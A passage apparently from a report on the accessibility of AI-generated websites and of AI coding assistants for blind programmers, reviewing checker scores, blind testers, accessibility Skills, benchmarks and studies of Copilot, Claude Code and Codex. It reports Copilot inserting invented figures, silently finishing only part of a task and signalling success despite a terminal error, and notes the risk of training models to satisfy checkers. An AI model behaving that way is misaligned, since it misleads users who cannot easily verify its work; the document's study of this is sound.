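| One submit button without a label | 1/500 = 0.002 | 1/40 = 0.025 | 98.65 |

The second site looks almost perfect, but a blind user who can't identify the submit button can't send the form. On the first site, the faults might be mostly pale captions, and the same user might finish every task. As with Lighthouse, the score doesn't depend on where a fault is or what it prevents. The 90 sites' average score of 88.33 therefore doesn't mean they were 88% usable.

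### Comparing the checkers with three blind testers

Huq and colleagues recruited three blind testers from Program-L, a mailing list for blind and visually impaired programmers. Each spent about an hour and a half on the same six websites. Three of these were ordinary sites from the study, one from each project, and the other three were versions of the same sites that agents had built with accessibility instructions. The testers attempted set tasks, and the researchers held back help at first so that they could see what was causing trouble. These are the results for the three ordinary sites:

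| Site | Elements the checkers flagged | Criteria violated | Issues each tester reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course catalogue | 6 | 4 | 4, 2, 3 |
| Meal planner | 15 | 2 | 10, 7, 5 |
| Travel journal | 25 | 2 | 2, 2, 3 |

The travel journal had the most flagged elements, but each tester reported only two or three issues with it. The meal planner had 15 flagged elements, and testers reported between five and ten issues with it.

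Contrast may be part of the explanation. All 90 sites failed the contrast criterion, and all 30 meal planners also failed the one on names and roles. This planner violated only two criteria, which must have been those two, so at least some of its flagged elements had faults that a screen-reader user could notice. The travel journal violated contrast and one other criterion. If most of its 25 flagged elements were low-contrast text, the testers could not have noticed those faults.

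The tasks also differed. Creating a recipe means filling in a long form, which gives a tester more chances to get stuck than reading an itinerary does, so a tester could have more problems on the planner even if its code were equally good.

Three sites are far too few to show that checkers and blind testers disagree. Even if the two counts were unrelated, the site with the most flagged elements would have the fewest reported issues one time in three. The researchers also chose all three sites from the top quarter of accessibility scores. Checkers and testers might agree much more when comparing a good site with a terrible one.

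Huq and colleagues say that the user tests corroborated the automated findings, but the published counts don't show which of the testers' issues involved elements that a checker had flagged. To find out, the researchers would have to match each issue to a violation, as Power and colleagues matched users' problems to WCAG criteria in 2012. The tests do show that blind people have trouble even on the sites that score best.

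### Accessibility instructions that broke features

A Skill is a file of instructions that an agent loads when a task seems to need it, sometimes with scripts that the agent can run. Huq and colleagues found 3,658 different Skills on GitHub that were mainly about web accessibility. From the 50 most widely copied, they chose one for general accessibility audits and one with scripts for calculating contrast. They edited the descriptions of both so that agents would use the Skills without being asked, then had the agents rebuild 24 of the sites with each one.

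| Average for the 24 matched sites | No Skill | General Skill | Contrast Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility score | 88.06 | 92.13 | 92.56 |
| Elements that failed contrast | 12.5% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Functional correctness | 97.4% | 78.4% | 94.3% |
| Runs with an accessibility check | 0 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 19 of 24 |

The general Skill raised the average accessibility score by 4.07 points, although five of the 24 sites got worse. Neither Skill eliminated all violations from any site. The contrast Skill includes scripts, but it did not beat the general Skill on contrast by a statistically significant margin.

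The blind testers also reported slightly fewer issues on the three sites that agents had built with the general Skill:

| Site | Tester 1 | Tester 2 | Tester 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course catalogue | 4 → 2 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 3 |
| Meal planner | 10 → 9 | 7 → 5 | 5 → 6 |
| Travel journal | 2 → 2 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 3 |

The number of issues fell in five of the nine comparisons, stayed the same in three and rose in one. The total fell from 38 to 32. This is weak evidence that the Skill helped, because if it made no difference, at least five of the six changes would be improvements about 11% of the time. The testers also did the same tasks on both versions of a site, so practice on one could have helped them with the other, and the paper doesn't say whether the order varied.

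The general Skill had a much larger effect on whether the sites worked. Functional correctness fell by 19 points overall, and from 93.1% to 62.5% for the meal planners. A few of the eight planners may have broken completely, since five perfect sites and three that failed every test would average exactly 62.5%. Such failures matter to blind visitors too, because a properly labelled "Save recipe" button doesn't help them if saving no longer works.

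The loss of function also makes the gain in accessibility less certain. If a dialog no longer opens, the script can't reach it and the checkers can't find faults in it. The meal planners had both the largest drop in functional correctness and the largest rise in accessibility score (7.18 points). The paper does not examine whether the two are connected. One fairly easy check would be to compare accessibility scores with and without the Skill, using only the sites that passed every functional test.

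### How added ARIA creates new faults

In several runs with the general Skill, the agent's repairs introduced a new kind of violation. The agent gave a control a more descriptive `aria-label` that didn't contain the words on the screen. One of the course catalogues built without a Skill already had this fault. In simplified form, its code was:

```html
<button aria-label="Go to course catalog">
  Epoch: History, in context
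</button>
```

An `aria-label` replaces the visible text as the button's name. A screen-reader user hears "Go to course catalog, button", which is arguably clearer. But someone who controls the computer by voice will read the screen and say "click Epoch", and the speech software may find no control with that name. This is why criterion 2.5.3 requires the name to include the visible words. The simplest fix is to delete the `aria-label`.

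Blind testers would probably miss this fault, because the name they hear makes sense.

Roles can cause worse problems because they change what screen-reader users expect. Giving a list the role "menu" leads users to expect menu items that they can move between with the arrow keys. The role adds neither the items nor the keyboard behavior, so an agent that adds only the role makes the list more confusing. Six of the 30 meal planners had menus or grids with an invalid structure. On the travel journals, some agents gave a whole chart the role of an image while leaving interactive parts inside it. Assistive technology treats such a chart as a single picture, so a user may never learn that it contains buttons.

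Suh et al. (2025) had already found that models add more ARIA when a prompt asks for accessible code, which leads to more violations involving ARIA. Huq and colleagues recommend that agents use ordinary HTML elements where possible, avoid unnecessary ARIA and rerun the checkers after each repair. Rerunning the checkers would catch an invalid menu or a mismatched label.

### Who has to ask for accessibility?

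Huq and colleagues wanted the Skills to load automatically because developers seldom ask for accessibility. The best evidence that they seldom ask dates from when assistants mostly suggested code to a programmer. Mowar, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *CodeA11y*, watched 16 developers, nearly all of them students, add features to two websites with and without GitHub Copilot. Each task included an accessibility requirement that the instructions didn't mention, such as adding labels to a form.

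None of the developers asked Copilot for accessible code, not even the two who knew about WCAG. They asked for things like a grey background. Copilot sometimes added labels anyway, apparently by imitating other parts of the site, but accessibility did not differ significantly with or without Copilot.

Some developers also pasted in Copilot's code without adding text alternatives for images, which Copilot had left empty with a note to fill them in. Checkers didn't flag these images because an empty text alternative is the correct way to mark an image as decorative.

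In response, Mowar and colleagues built CodeA11y, an extension to Copilot. It writes accessible code by default, passes on errors from an axe checker and reminds developers about work they need to finish by hand. In a test with 20 other novices, contrast, form labels and text alternatives were significantly better with CodeA11y than with ordinary Copilot. Only four of the 20 noticed that the extension was giving them accessibility advice. Nobody left a text alternative empty this time, but half of the participants still wrote uninformative ones.

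Other researchers have used checkers while generating code or training models. Suh et al. built FeedA11y, which gives a checker's report back to the model and has it try again. This produced more accessible code than ordinary prompting. *A11YN* (2025) trains a model with penalties for the violations that a checker detects, which reduced the model's rate of violations by 60%.

Both approaches risk training the model to satisfy the checker. Calò, Gurita and De Russis (2026), in *Measuring the Semantic Accessibility Gap in LLM-Generated Web UIs*, warn that rewarding a model for including text alternatives does little to make them descriptive. In 300 pages generated by three models, they report 541 faults that automated checkers pass, such as `alt="image"` or a link labelled only "Click here".

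That number is uncertain. The paper's breakdown by type adds up to 1,086, about twice the stated total. The judges were language models, and they found between 80% and 92% of the faults the researchers had planted. Four human experts who labelled parts of nine pages agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance would predict. They disagreed, for example, about whether "Submit" is a good enough label when a page has only one form. No screen-reader users took part, and Calò and colleagues say people with disabilities would have to confirm whether these faults are real barriers.

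Automated checkers and human experts can disagree about whether accessibility instructions help. Guriţă and Vatavu (2025), in *When LLM-Generated Code Perpetuates User Interface Accessibility Barriers*, asked two older models to write the home page of a banking app, with and without a list of accessibility requirements. Adding the requirements slightly raised the violation rate measured by the checker MAUVE++, from 15.9% to 17.3%, but cut the rate found by two human experts from 58% to 19%.

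The experts and the checker assessed different things. MAUVE++ covered 50 criteria, while the experts judged ten, including keyboard operation, where violations fell from 80% of pages to none. The prompt also named several things the experts graded, such as contrast and touch-target size, so their figures probably overstate the general improvement. Still, a benchmark that used only MAUVE++ would have shown no benefit from asking for accessibility.

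### Benchmarks of accessible code

Two public benchmarks from 2026 compare models on the accessibility of the pages they write. Both rely on automated tests alone.

The GAAD Foundation, an accessibility charity, produces AIMAC, the AI Model Accessibility Checker, in partnership with the software company ServiceNow. The January 2026 edition tested 37 models on 28 types of web page, using prompts that didn't mention accessibility, and ran axe-core on the results. Low contrast accounted for 82.8% of the violations.

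AIMAC's score, called "debt", takes some account of how serious a fault is. A critical fault such as a nameless button starts at 5 points and a serious one such as low contrast at 2. Repeats of the same fault add progressively less:

points = starting value × (1 + *k* × log₂ *N*)

Here *N* is the number of times the fault occurs on the page, and *k* is 0.75 for critical faults, 0.33 for contrast and 0.5 for other serious faults. Fifty pieces of pale text add 2 × (1 + 0.33 × 5.64), or 5.7 points, while one nameless button adds 5. Huq and colleagues' score for the invented 500-element site would fall by 6.25 points for the pale text and by only 1.35 for the button. AIMAC's weighting is closer to what matters to a blind user, but it gives the same weight to a nameless submit button and a nameless button in the footer.

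AIMAC's *Government* page also compares AI-written government home pages, which averaged 9.4 violations, with real government sites, which averaged 37.2 errors in WebAIM's survey. The gap is weak evidence that AI writes more accessible pages than people do, because the two figures come from different checkers and a real government site has more that can go wrong than a page a model writes from one prompt. Suh et al. made a better comparison by having models recreate existing websites, and found that the models' code was often more accessible than the original.

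Microsoft's *A11y LLM Eval report* adds hand-written tests for each kind of component. For a group of checkboxes, for example, the tests check whether the group has a label and whether the space bar ticks a box. Eight models each attempted 32 prompts five times, and 12% of the 1,280 samples passed every test. For the best model, GPT-5.4 Mini, 25% of samples did.

The hand-written tests made a large difference. The 1,280 samples failed standard axe-core rules about 600 times in total, apparently with each rule counted once per sample, so at least half of the samples passed every rule. In one version of the checkbox task, 70% of samples gave the group no accessible label. A screen-reader user might hear "Email, checkbox" without learning that the question was how they wanted the company to contact them.

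Fairchild, in *AI-generated accessibility, an update*, says that the one-line instruction "All output MUST be accessible" raised the pass rate from 12% to 37%, and a longer set of instructions raised it to 60%. A Skill that had the model write the page and then review it against a checklist reached 86%, but needed about five and a half times as much input text. Microsoft's headline results don't measure whether the pages still did everything the prompt had asked for, and Huq and colleagues' general Skill made pages worse in that respect.

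| Evaluation | What the models wrote | Who or what judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Mowar and colleagues | Changes to two websites, with developers | Axe-core and the researchers |
| Suh et al. | New versions of existing websites | Two checkers |
| Guriţă and Vatavu | Banking home pages | A checker and two experts |
| Calò and colleagues | 300 single pages | Language models, plus four experts on nine pages |
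| AIMAC | 28 types of page | Axe-core |
| Microsoft | Components and pages from 32 prompts | Axe-core and hand-written tests |
| Huq and colleagues | Complete websites | Three checkers, plus three blind testers on six sites |

Only Huq and colleagues had screen-reader users try the results. AIMAC and Microsoft both state that a good score doesn't guarantee an accessible page, and Fairchild recommends continued testing by people, including people with disabilities.

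It is hard to know without such testing which model a blind visitor would want a developer to use. In Microsoft's ranking, GPT-5.4 Mini comes first, with an average of 0.26 axe-core failures per sample, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes sixth, with 8.81. But most axe-core failures in the benchmark involve contrast. On the hand-written tests, the two models score nearly the same, with 1.20 and 1.21 failures. Claude Opus 4.7, which ranks fourth overall, does best on those tests, with 0.96.

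## What happens when blind programmers use an AI coding assistant?

Blind programmers can do real work with AI coding assistants, and some now build interfaces they used to avoid. But when researchers watched them work, the programmers sometimes couldn't find the assistant's replies, lost track of where they were, or missed errors that were on the screen. The two main studies used GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), a free programming editor. Microsoft makes the editor, owns GitHub and employed some of the researchers in both studies.

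### Ten developers who all finished

Flores-Saviaga, Hanrahan and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI Coding Assistants on Developers*, observed ten developers, six with no vision and four with low vision, in remote sessions of about 90 minutes. All were men, with 2 to 32 years' experience. After some training in Copilot, each wrote a program that takes a birthday and calculates the days until the next one, and tests for it. They then looked for errors in the code Copilot generated, thinking aloud as they worked.

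All ten participants completed the task, so a completion score would not have detected any problems. One developer with low vision pasted the instructions into the chat and got back a nearly finished program. When a task is this easy for the model, completion depends mostly on Copilot and is a poor measure of how well people can use it.

The observations were less encouraging. One blind developer typed a question in the chat panel, then repeatedly pressed the up and down arrows to try to find the answer. His focus was still on the question, and nothing directed him to the answer, as happens when a chat panel has no live region.

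Copilot also offers "ghost text", pale code that appears ahead of the cursor and that users accept by pressing Tab. Screen-reader users often press Tab to move around a program's controls, and one blind developer thought he had accepted a suggestion by accident. He wasn't certain, so he had to check his file for code he hadn't read.

Copilot sometimes switched the view to newly generated code without announcing it. Getting to the chat panel was slow. One developer had to press F6 a couple of times and then Tab a couple of times, and by the time he got back to his code, he had forgotten what he was thinking about. For another developer, who used screen magnification, suggestions appeared outside the part of the screen he had enlarged.

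Some developers wanted Copilot to stop for a while. One blind developer turned off his screen reader's speech when ghost text appeared so that he could think. Another wanted a mode that let him write all his code, however buggy, and look for errors afterwards. Flores-Saviaga and colleagues call these pauses "AI timeouts". Other participants welcomed the suggestions, including one who said Copilot had reminded him to handle invalid input earlier than he would have on his own. An easy way to switch suggestions off and on would suit both groups better than making fewer suggestions.

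The study shows that these problems occur but not how often, because the paper doesn't count them. The paper also attributes almost the same remark, about Copilot being a couple of steps ahead, to two different participants. This has little effect on the findings, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on any one participant's remarks.

### Sixteen programmers and four harder tasks

Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era*, found that models could easily solve many published programming tasks from a simple prompt. They therefore revised their tasks until advanced models could no longer solve them in one attempt, so that participants would have to review Copilot's work and ask for corrections.

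The 16 participants used a screen reader as their main way of programming. Thirteen were totally blind and three had low vision. After a tutorial, each had about an hour for one of four tasks, chosen at random:

- **Chat server:** write the code that handles users' messages, then add a command for quitting.
- **Chat client:** write the networking code with unfamiliar libraries, then add the same command.
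- **Data report:** put figures from a data file into a table in a report, then clean the data, calculate correlations and add those too.
- **Calculator:** find and fix the bugs in someone else's code, ten in the Python version and nine in JavaScript.

Two sighted engineers had tried each task beforehand, also with Copilot, to check its difficulty. Four people in the study then attempted each one:

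| Task | Sighted engineers' time | Requirements met by each screen-reader user |
|---|---|---|
| Chat server | About 30 minutes | 2 of 2, 1 of 2, 0 of 2, 0 of 2 |
| Chat client | About 30 minutes | 1 of 2, 1 of 2, 0 of 2, 0 of 2 |
| Data report | About 20 minutes | 1 of 2 for all four people |
| Calculator | Most bugs within 40 minutes | 9 of 10, 8 of 10, 6 of 10, 3 of 9 |

Only one of the 16 met every requirement, and four met none. Nobody finished the data report, which the sighted engineers found the easiest task.

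These figures can't show how much of the difference comes from using a screen reader. The engineers were professionals with more than five years' experience each, while the screen-reader users included two students and two masseurs, and five of the 16 had programmed for five years or less. Most of the screen-reader users had little experience of assistants built into an editor, and the paper doesn't say how well the engineers knew Copilot. The screen-reader users were also thinking aloud, which takes time, but an interviewer helped them when they got stuck. A controlled comparison would need sighted programmers with similar experience who were given the same tutorial and help.

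Practice with this kind of tool may have helped. The person who met every requirement had nine years' experience and had already used an agent in Cursor, a competing editor. The only other participant who had used an agent there fixed eight of the ten calculator bugs. But the best calculator result, nine out of ten, came from someone who programmed only a few times a month and had used chatbots such as ChatGPT.

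### Where the hour went

Participants spent an average of 61 minutes on their task. Chen and colleagues counted 44 of those minutes as programming, leaving out interruptions such as network problems. Participants did the work for 38 of the 44 minutes and Copilot for the other six.

Participants spent 11.73 minutes reviewing Copilot's replies and code, longer than on any other activity. They spent 7.51 minutes prompting and sent about eight prompts each on average. The prompting time included 1.59 minutes of preparation, such as opening the chat panel and choosing a mode, a model and the files for Copilot to read. Reviewing and prompting together made up half of the human effort.

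Participants reviewed Copilot's work in several places. The message list shows the conversation as a series of blocks, while the accessible view puts a reply into a single window of plain text:

| Where participants reviewed | Average number of times | Average total minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible view | 3.4 | 3.18 |
| Code editor, before accepting changes | 2.1 | 2.61 |
| Code editor, after accepting changes | 2.6 | 2.47 |
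| Message list | 2.5 | 2.14 |

The researchers didn't time the sighted engineers' reviewing separately, so we can't tell how much longer it takes by ear. Participants did explain why it is hard. Here is an invented change of the kind a programmer might have to approve, with a minus sign marking the old line and a plus sign the new one:

```diff
  total = price * count
- if count > 10:
+ if count >= 10:
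      total = total * 0.9
```

A sighted programmer sees the two coloured lines one above the other and can compare them character by character. Someone listening to a screen reader hears four lines in order and has to remember the second while listening to the third to notice the extra equals sign. One participant wanted a shortcut for switching between the old and new versions, and another lost count of how many changes he still had to review.

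Six participants used Copilot to help check its own work, for example by asking it whether the tests covered everything. This saves listening time, but if the model misinterpreted the task, its check may also be wrong.

Participants became more cautious after the first session. Copilot's chat panel had three modes at the time: Ask mode answered questions, Edit mode changed files on request, and Agent mode carried out whole tasks on its own. Participants used Agent mode most during the study tasks. Two weeks later, 12 of the 15 returning participants said they often used Ask mode, 10 said Agent mode and 5 said Edit mode. Many considered Ask mode safer because it couldn't change their files without permission. One participant who avoided Agent mode said he could never be sure he had checked everything it had changed.

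### Errors that the interviewer had to point out

In several sessions, the participant didn't know that anything had gone wrong until the interviewer said so.

One participant let Copilot run some code, and the message list showed the run as successful. But the terminal, a separate panel where commands print their results, showed an error. The participant moved between the message list and the editor to review the changes and checked the terminal only when the interviewer mentioned it.

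Another participant gave Copilot the whole report file and expected it to complete every part. It completed only the first and didn't mention the others. He found out from the interviewer, and said that if Copilot hadn't read everything, it should have told him.

Two people working on the data report had calculated the correct results, which were in the terminal. They asked Copilot to copy them into the report, but it inserted invented figures. Even after the interviewer warned them, they spent a long time working out what had happened, because they had to keep switching between the terminal and the report to compare numbers. One of them asked how he was supposed to verify anything if the assistant could lie.

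Agent mode also left participants unsure whose turn it was. When Copilot needed approval to run a command, VS Code announced "Action required: Run command in terminal" but then went back to announcing "Progress", as it did while Copilot was working, so participants kept waiting when they needed to respond. Anyone who missed the first announcement had no quick way to hear it again. The interviewer, whom one participant called "my accessibility feature", told people what was happening whenever they asked.

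Keyboard focus also caused trouble. One person accidentally pressed a shortcut that moved her from the chat box to the editor, and then typed text meant for Copilot into an open file.

The interviewer helped participants, so the task results probably overstate what they would have achieved alone. Someone working at home might have handed in the invented figures.

### Which faults belong to the interface, and which to the model?

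A failure comes at least partly from the model's behaviour if it would not have happened had the model worked perfectly. It comes from the interface if a sighted programmer could have seen what the screen-reader user missed. Some failures have both causes, while others are general design problems that any user would encounter.

| What happened | Source of the trouble |
|---|---|
| VS Code announced "Progress" while Copilot was waiting for approval | Interface |
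| Focus moved from the chat box to the editor without the user realising | Interface |
| A participant selected several lines for Copilot to read, but heard only the file's name | Interface |
| To hear which mode was on, the user had to open the menu | Interface |
| Copilot put invented figures in a report | Model |
| Copilot did part of a job and didn't mention the rest | Model |
| Copilot chose whether to read data by row or by column without asking | Model |
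| The message list showed success while the terminal showed an error | Interface and model |
| Ctrl+Enter accepted a change in the chat panel but opened a new window in the editor | Any user |
| The undo button was in the user's own message, where people didn't look for it | Any user |
| Participants couldn't tell which of the models on offer suited their task | Any user |

This classification is partly a matter of judgement. Sighted programmers also accept wrong code, and nobody observed them doing the same tasks, so we don't know how many would have seen the error in the terminal or noticed the invented figures.

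Even so, the source of a fault affects how to fix it. A more accurate model would invent fewer figures, but it wouldn't make VS Code announce that focus had moved, and a perfectly accessible editor would still let a programmer approve a wrong result. Benchmarks usually score only the model's work, so they miss faults in the editor.

Faults that can affect any user may be harder for a screen-reader user to deal with. When the blind participant pressed Ctrl+Enter in the wrong place, a new panel opened and the participant asked, "Where am I? How do I close this?" A sighted programmer would see the panel and close it. Anyone can receive invented data, but comparing two sets of numbers in different panels takes longer when the user can hear only one at a time.

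The models in the study date from 2025, and later ones may well finish these tasks in one attempt. Users would then spend less time correcting Copilot, but they might have more code to review after each prompt, and reviewing code was already the slowest part of the work.

### What the assistants made possible

Participants in both studies thought the assistants were worth using. In Chen and colleagues' study, the most common use during the two weeks was building user interfaces, which is hard for someone who can't see the result.

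The participant who had met every requirement used to work mainly on programs without a visual interface. When he wrote a visual interface, he concentrated on keeping its parts from overlapping, which took a lot of mental effort. With Copilot, he turned users' complaints into prompts, had it check its own code, and then sent it screenshots of the result to check. He then read the code himself and asked a sighted colleague to look at the screen. He described the interfaces as usable but visually basic.

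He still needed the colleague, and Copilot's feedback on a screenshot may be wrong, especially about details such as contrast that he couldn't check himself. But when he asked for help, he already had a working interface and a short list of possible problems. Previously, he had to plan the whole layout without seeing it.

Others used Copilot to get information that their screen reader couldn't read. They had it recognise diagrams of the pins on electronic components, or turn pictures of code in blog posts into text they could edit. Another participant wanted Copilot to build an interface from a picture, but it replied that it couldn't work with images, whichever model he chose, and he gave up.

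Flores-Saviaga and colleagues' participants described more ordinary benefits. One disliked writing documentation and enjoyed handing it over to the assistant. Another could never remember how to convert dates in a particular language, and was glad to get the answer without searching manuals. Searching a manual takes longer with a screen reader, so this probably saves a blind programmer more time than a sighted one. The researchers add that an assistant can help people who are reluctant to keep asking colleagues.

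Several of Copilot's accessibility features worked well for at least some people:

- **Keyboard shortcuts:** one participant said he would probably get lost in the interface without them. The same shortcut opened and closed the chat panel, which another found very convenient.
- **Sounds:** Copilot played a continuous sound while it worked, so people could do something else until it stopped. Other sounds marked added, changed or deleted code. Some participants mixed these up, but one who had found them confusing at first came to prefer them to spoken messages.
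- **The accessible view:** people could read a reply with the arrow keys alone and return to the chat box when they closed it. It could leave out information, such as which files had changed.
- **The message list:** users who were comfortable with browse mode could jump straight to headings and buttons. Another participant never switched modes in a program as complex as VS Code, and found the same list hard to follow.

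Two participants also thought Copilot easier to use than Cursor, where the chat box and code blocks were both announced as "Input". One of them had written his own additions to NVDA to label these elements better. A user on Cursor's forum reported that neither NVDA nor Narrator, Windows' built-in screen reader, could read the chat's answers (*The CTRL + L UI is not accessible with a screen reader*).

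The evidence for these benefits is mainly participants' own reports. In their diaries, they recorded 16 satisfactory and 15 unsatisfactory experiences. The researchers had asked for notable good and bad experiences and supplied one example of each, so this split doesn't show how often Copilot worked. Of the ten rating questions, only one had an average that changed significantly over the two weeks. Participants agreed more strongly that Copilot wouldn't lead them into bad habits, such as accepting code without fully understanding it (from 5.0 to 6.1 out of 7, *p* = 0.02). If the ten questions were independent, chance alone would produce at least one *p*-value of 0.02 or lower about 18% of the time.

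No participants did the tasks without Copilot either, so the study can't show how much it helped. Microsoft Research's public summary, *Microsoft study shows AI assistants help with development for programmers*, presents the benefits first and lists eight improvements the tools need. It doesn't mention that only one of the 16 participants met every requirement.

Blind people have also started using assistants to fix software that other companies won't fix. In *Can we talk about vibe coding?*, a discussion on AppleVis, a website for blind users of Apple products, mr grieves (2026) describes how a change to BitBucket, a service for storing code, made a feature they needed for work almost impossible to use with VoiceOver. After struggling for about eight months, they installed OpenAI's Codex. A contributor to AFB's website thinks using assistants this way could be very valuable, because people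 without advanced coding knowledge can try to correct accessibility problems themselves. In the contributor's experience, blind people most often use Claude and Codex for coding.

### What has changed in VS Code

Microsoft has since changed several things that participants complained about. The accessible view used to show newly arrived parts of a reply only after the user closed and reopened it. According to Microsoft's *December 2025 (version 1.108)* (2026), the view now adds text as Copilot generates it.

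Microsoft's *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026) describes a larger set of improvements:

| Situation | What VS Code now does |
|---|---|
| Copilot asks a question or needs approval | Plays a sound and can show a notification from the operating system, even if the user is in another window |
| Copilot asks several questions | Announces the position of each one, such as "Question 1 of 3" |
| A question appears while the user is doing something else | Leaves the focus where it is, if screen reader mode is on |
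| The user closes the accessible view during a reply and reopens it | Returns to the place where they stopped reading |
| The reply includes the model's reasoning | Lets the user include or leave out the reasoning in the accessible view |

The sound should help people who couldn't tell that Copilot was waiting for them, though they have to learn to recognize it. It is unclear from the release's list of accessibility changes whether "Progress" still follows a request for approval. Remembering the reader's place also involves a compromise. One participant in the 2025 study liked the accessible view because he could be sure it would open at the top, but he can no longer rely on that during a reply.

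In the same release, Microsoft also hid Edit mode by default because Agent mode can do everything Edit mode did. This could matter to screen-reader users. Three participants in Chen and colleagues' study had preferred Edit mode to Agent mode, and one explained that he knew exactly which files he needed and didn't want the assistant to look elsewhere. Users can restore Edit mode if they know about the setting for it.

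VS Code also now shows each command's output in the chat, in a collapsed section under a short heading. Having the output in the same panel as the reply could help someone like the participant who missed the error in the terminal, but only if the heading shows that the command failed or the user opens the section.

Another update, available since July, can keep the cursor in place in the terminal's accessible view when new lines arrive (GitHub, 2026). Users can then read the output at their own speed without repeated interruptions.

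Some blind programmers already use agents in VS Code this way. *Accessible AI agents* (CV, 2026), a message to a mailing list for blind people in computing, recommends opening the accessible view with Alt+F2 and approving each command with Ctrl+Enter. It adds that users can speed things up by permanently allowing certain operations. That reduces interruptions, but users also lose the chance to hear those commands before they run.

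Release notes show that Microsoft has added a feature, but not how well it works for people. It would take new sessions with screen-reader users to find out whether, without help, they now notice a failed command or a request for approval.

### Why text in a terminal can be hard to read

Several assistants also run in a terminal. Terminal programs can be inaccessible even though everything in them is text, as xogium.me's *The text mode lie* explains in an account of using them with a screen reader. Sighted developers often assume that the text makes these programs accessible.

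A traditional command-line program prints each result below the last, so a screen reader can read them in order. Many newer programs treat the terminal as a grid. To update a timer at the bottom of the screen, such a program moves the cursor there, writes the new time and moves the cursor back. A sighted user sees only the time change, but a screen reader that follows the cursor may read "Responding… time elapsed 1s", then part of an old message, then the timer again, while the user is trying to type.

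The example in the account is Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, which people control by typing commands in a terminal. Pasting text into it could crash the screen reader NVDA, apparently because the program redrew the whole conversation at once. In long conversations, a typed letter could take up to ten seconds to appear. A bot closed the report meant to track these accessibility problems because it had been inactive for a while.

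Google's developers had given screen readers some attention. In August 2025, chrstnb (2025) proposed changes to Gemini CLI that would improve how it detects screen readers and adapt what it displays for them. The account on xogium.me describes one person's experience, and a terminal program can change a lot in a few months.

Developers of terminal-based assistants have less guidance than web developers. GitHub says there is no comprehensive equivalent of WCAG for terminals, only some high-level advice from W3C on software outside the web. So a terminal assistant can be very hard to use even if it doesn't clearly break any rule an auditor could cite.

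### Claude Code, Copilot CLI and Codex

Anthropic's Claude Code had a related fault. It drew its own cursor instead of using the terminal's, so screen readers couldn't follow it. In *Call for commenting on GitHub about a Claude Code inaccessibility issue*, Hinderer (2026) explained on AppleVis that blind users couldn't tell where they were when editing a prompt. People had already filed three reports of this on Anthropic's issue tracker, all of which had been closed and locked.

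Hinderer filed a fourth report in March 2026 and asked other users to comment on it. Anthropic fixed the cursor in prompts about a week later, in version 2.1.84, which suggests that the comments got its attention. The fix didn't cover menus, so Hinderer opened another report. Another user in the discussion had already given up on the terminal version and was happily using Claude's desktop app.

In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a screen reader mode that replaces Claude Code's visual layout with plain text in reading order. Anthropic's documentation describes several features that deal with problems like those in the two studies:

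- Each message begins with a label that identifies it as, for example, the user's prompt, Claude's reply or an error. Users can search for the labels to move around a long conversation.
- Menus become numbered lists, and the user types the number of an option. This avoids having to follow a cursor through the menu.
- Before approving a change to a file, the user can listen to it line by line, with plus and minus signs marking the added and removed lines.
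- A bell rings when Claude finishes a reply, needs an answer, or completes an operation that took more than five seconds.

An assistant's accessibility can depend on the user's other software. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code CLI with a screen reader* warns that some terminals turn off the alert sound by default, so a request for approval would be silent there. A programmer whose screen reader skips punctuation could also miss the plus and minus signs that mark added and removed lines.

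Anthropic lists other limitations. The mode doesn't turn on by itself when a screen reader is running, so a new user has to discover it while using the version that is harder to read. Claude Code doesn't announce when a typed command changes the permission mode, which controls what Claude may do without asking. Reading earlier output can also be difficult, because each new piece of text moves the terminal's cursor back to the prompt and the screen reader may follow it. NVDA users can prevent this by pressing the NVDA key and 6.

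GitHub's Copilot CLI had a screen reader mode when it became generally available in February 2026, according to GitHub. At first, users had to turn it on themselves. Since June, the mode has turned on automatically when the program detects a screen reader, and it labels icons and switches off animations (GitHub, 2026).

Small details can still cause trouble. In *Avoid using ? help command in disclaimer*, andyfeller reported that Copilot CLI's opening message told users to enter "?" for help. Screen readers have difficulty announcing such punctuation, so a user may not hear what to enter. andyfeller suggested using `/help` instead. GitHub has also asked people who use assistive technology about their experience of command-line tools, as Fable describes in *GitHub is helping shape more accessible CLI experiences through inclusive research*.

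Blind users' accounts of Codex are mixed. In Hinderer's discussion, mr grieves wrote in March 2026 that the terminal version worked pretty well except for the characters it used to draw boxes. They then realised they could ask Codex to stop drawing them. Signing in for the first time had been harder because they couldn't tell which option they were choosing, though they happened to pick the right one. When Codex asks a question, they usually press Enter to accept the default, which works as long as the default is what they want.

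In May 2026, NVDA users discussed a problem with keyboard focus in Codex. One suggested reaching the replies by jumping between headings. Riemer avoided the problem by running the terminal version inside tmux, a program that lets people scroll back through earlier output (*Focus issue in Codex*, 2026). He presses Ctrl+B and then the left bracket key to review a reply, and Q to start typing again.

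## Do coding benchmarks miss failures in the same way that accessibility checkers do?

Like an accessibility checker, a coding benchmark can pass a product that people fail to use. Most coding benchmarks miss more than checkers do, because they leave out the chat panel and the editor, whereas a checker at least inspects the page that people will use.

### What a coding benchmark scores

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark from 2023, consists of real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A program called a harness gives the model a report and the project's code from before the problem was fixed. The model edits the code, and the harness then runs two sets of tests. The first set failed before the original programmers' fix and passed after it, so it checks whether the model has solved the problem. The second set passed both before and after the fix, so it checks whether the model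 has broken something else. The model gets credit for a task only if every test passes, and its score is the percentage of tasks it solves. A later version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks.

Suppose a shop's discount should apply to orders of ten or more items, but the code applies it only to orders of eleven or more. The model changes `count > 10` to `count >= 10`, and the tests pass. Because nobody has to find or approve the change, the model would get the same credit if it had buried the change in forty lines of explanation or edited another file without mentioning it, as long as the tests still passed.

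Most of the AI-built websites in Huq and colleagues' study passed functional tests of this kind, but the blind testers had problems on every site they tried.

A benchmark's tests can also miss errors in the code itself, because they cover only the cases their writers thought of, so a pass is as limited as a pass from axe-core. A failed benchmark test is less conclusive than a real violation found by axe-core, which proves that the page doesn't conform to WCAG. The test may reject good code because, for example, an error message is worded differently from what the test expects.

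### From a correct answer to a correct decision

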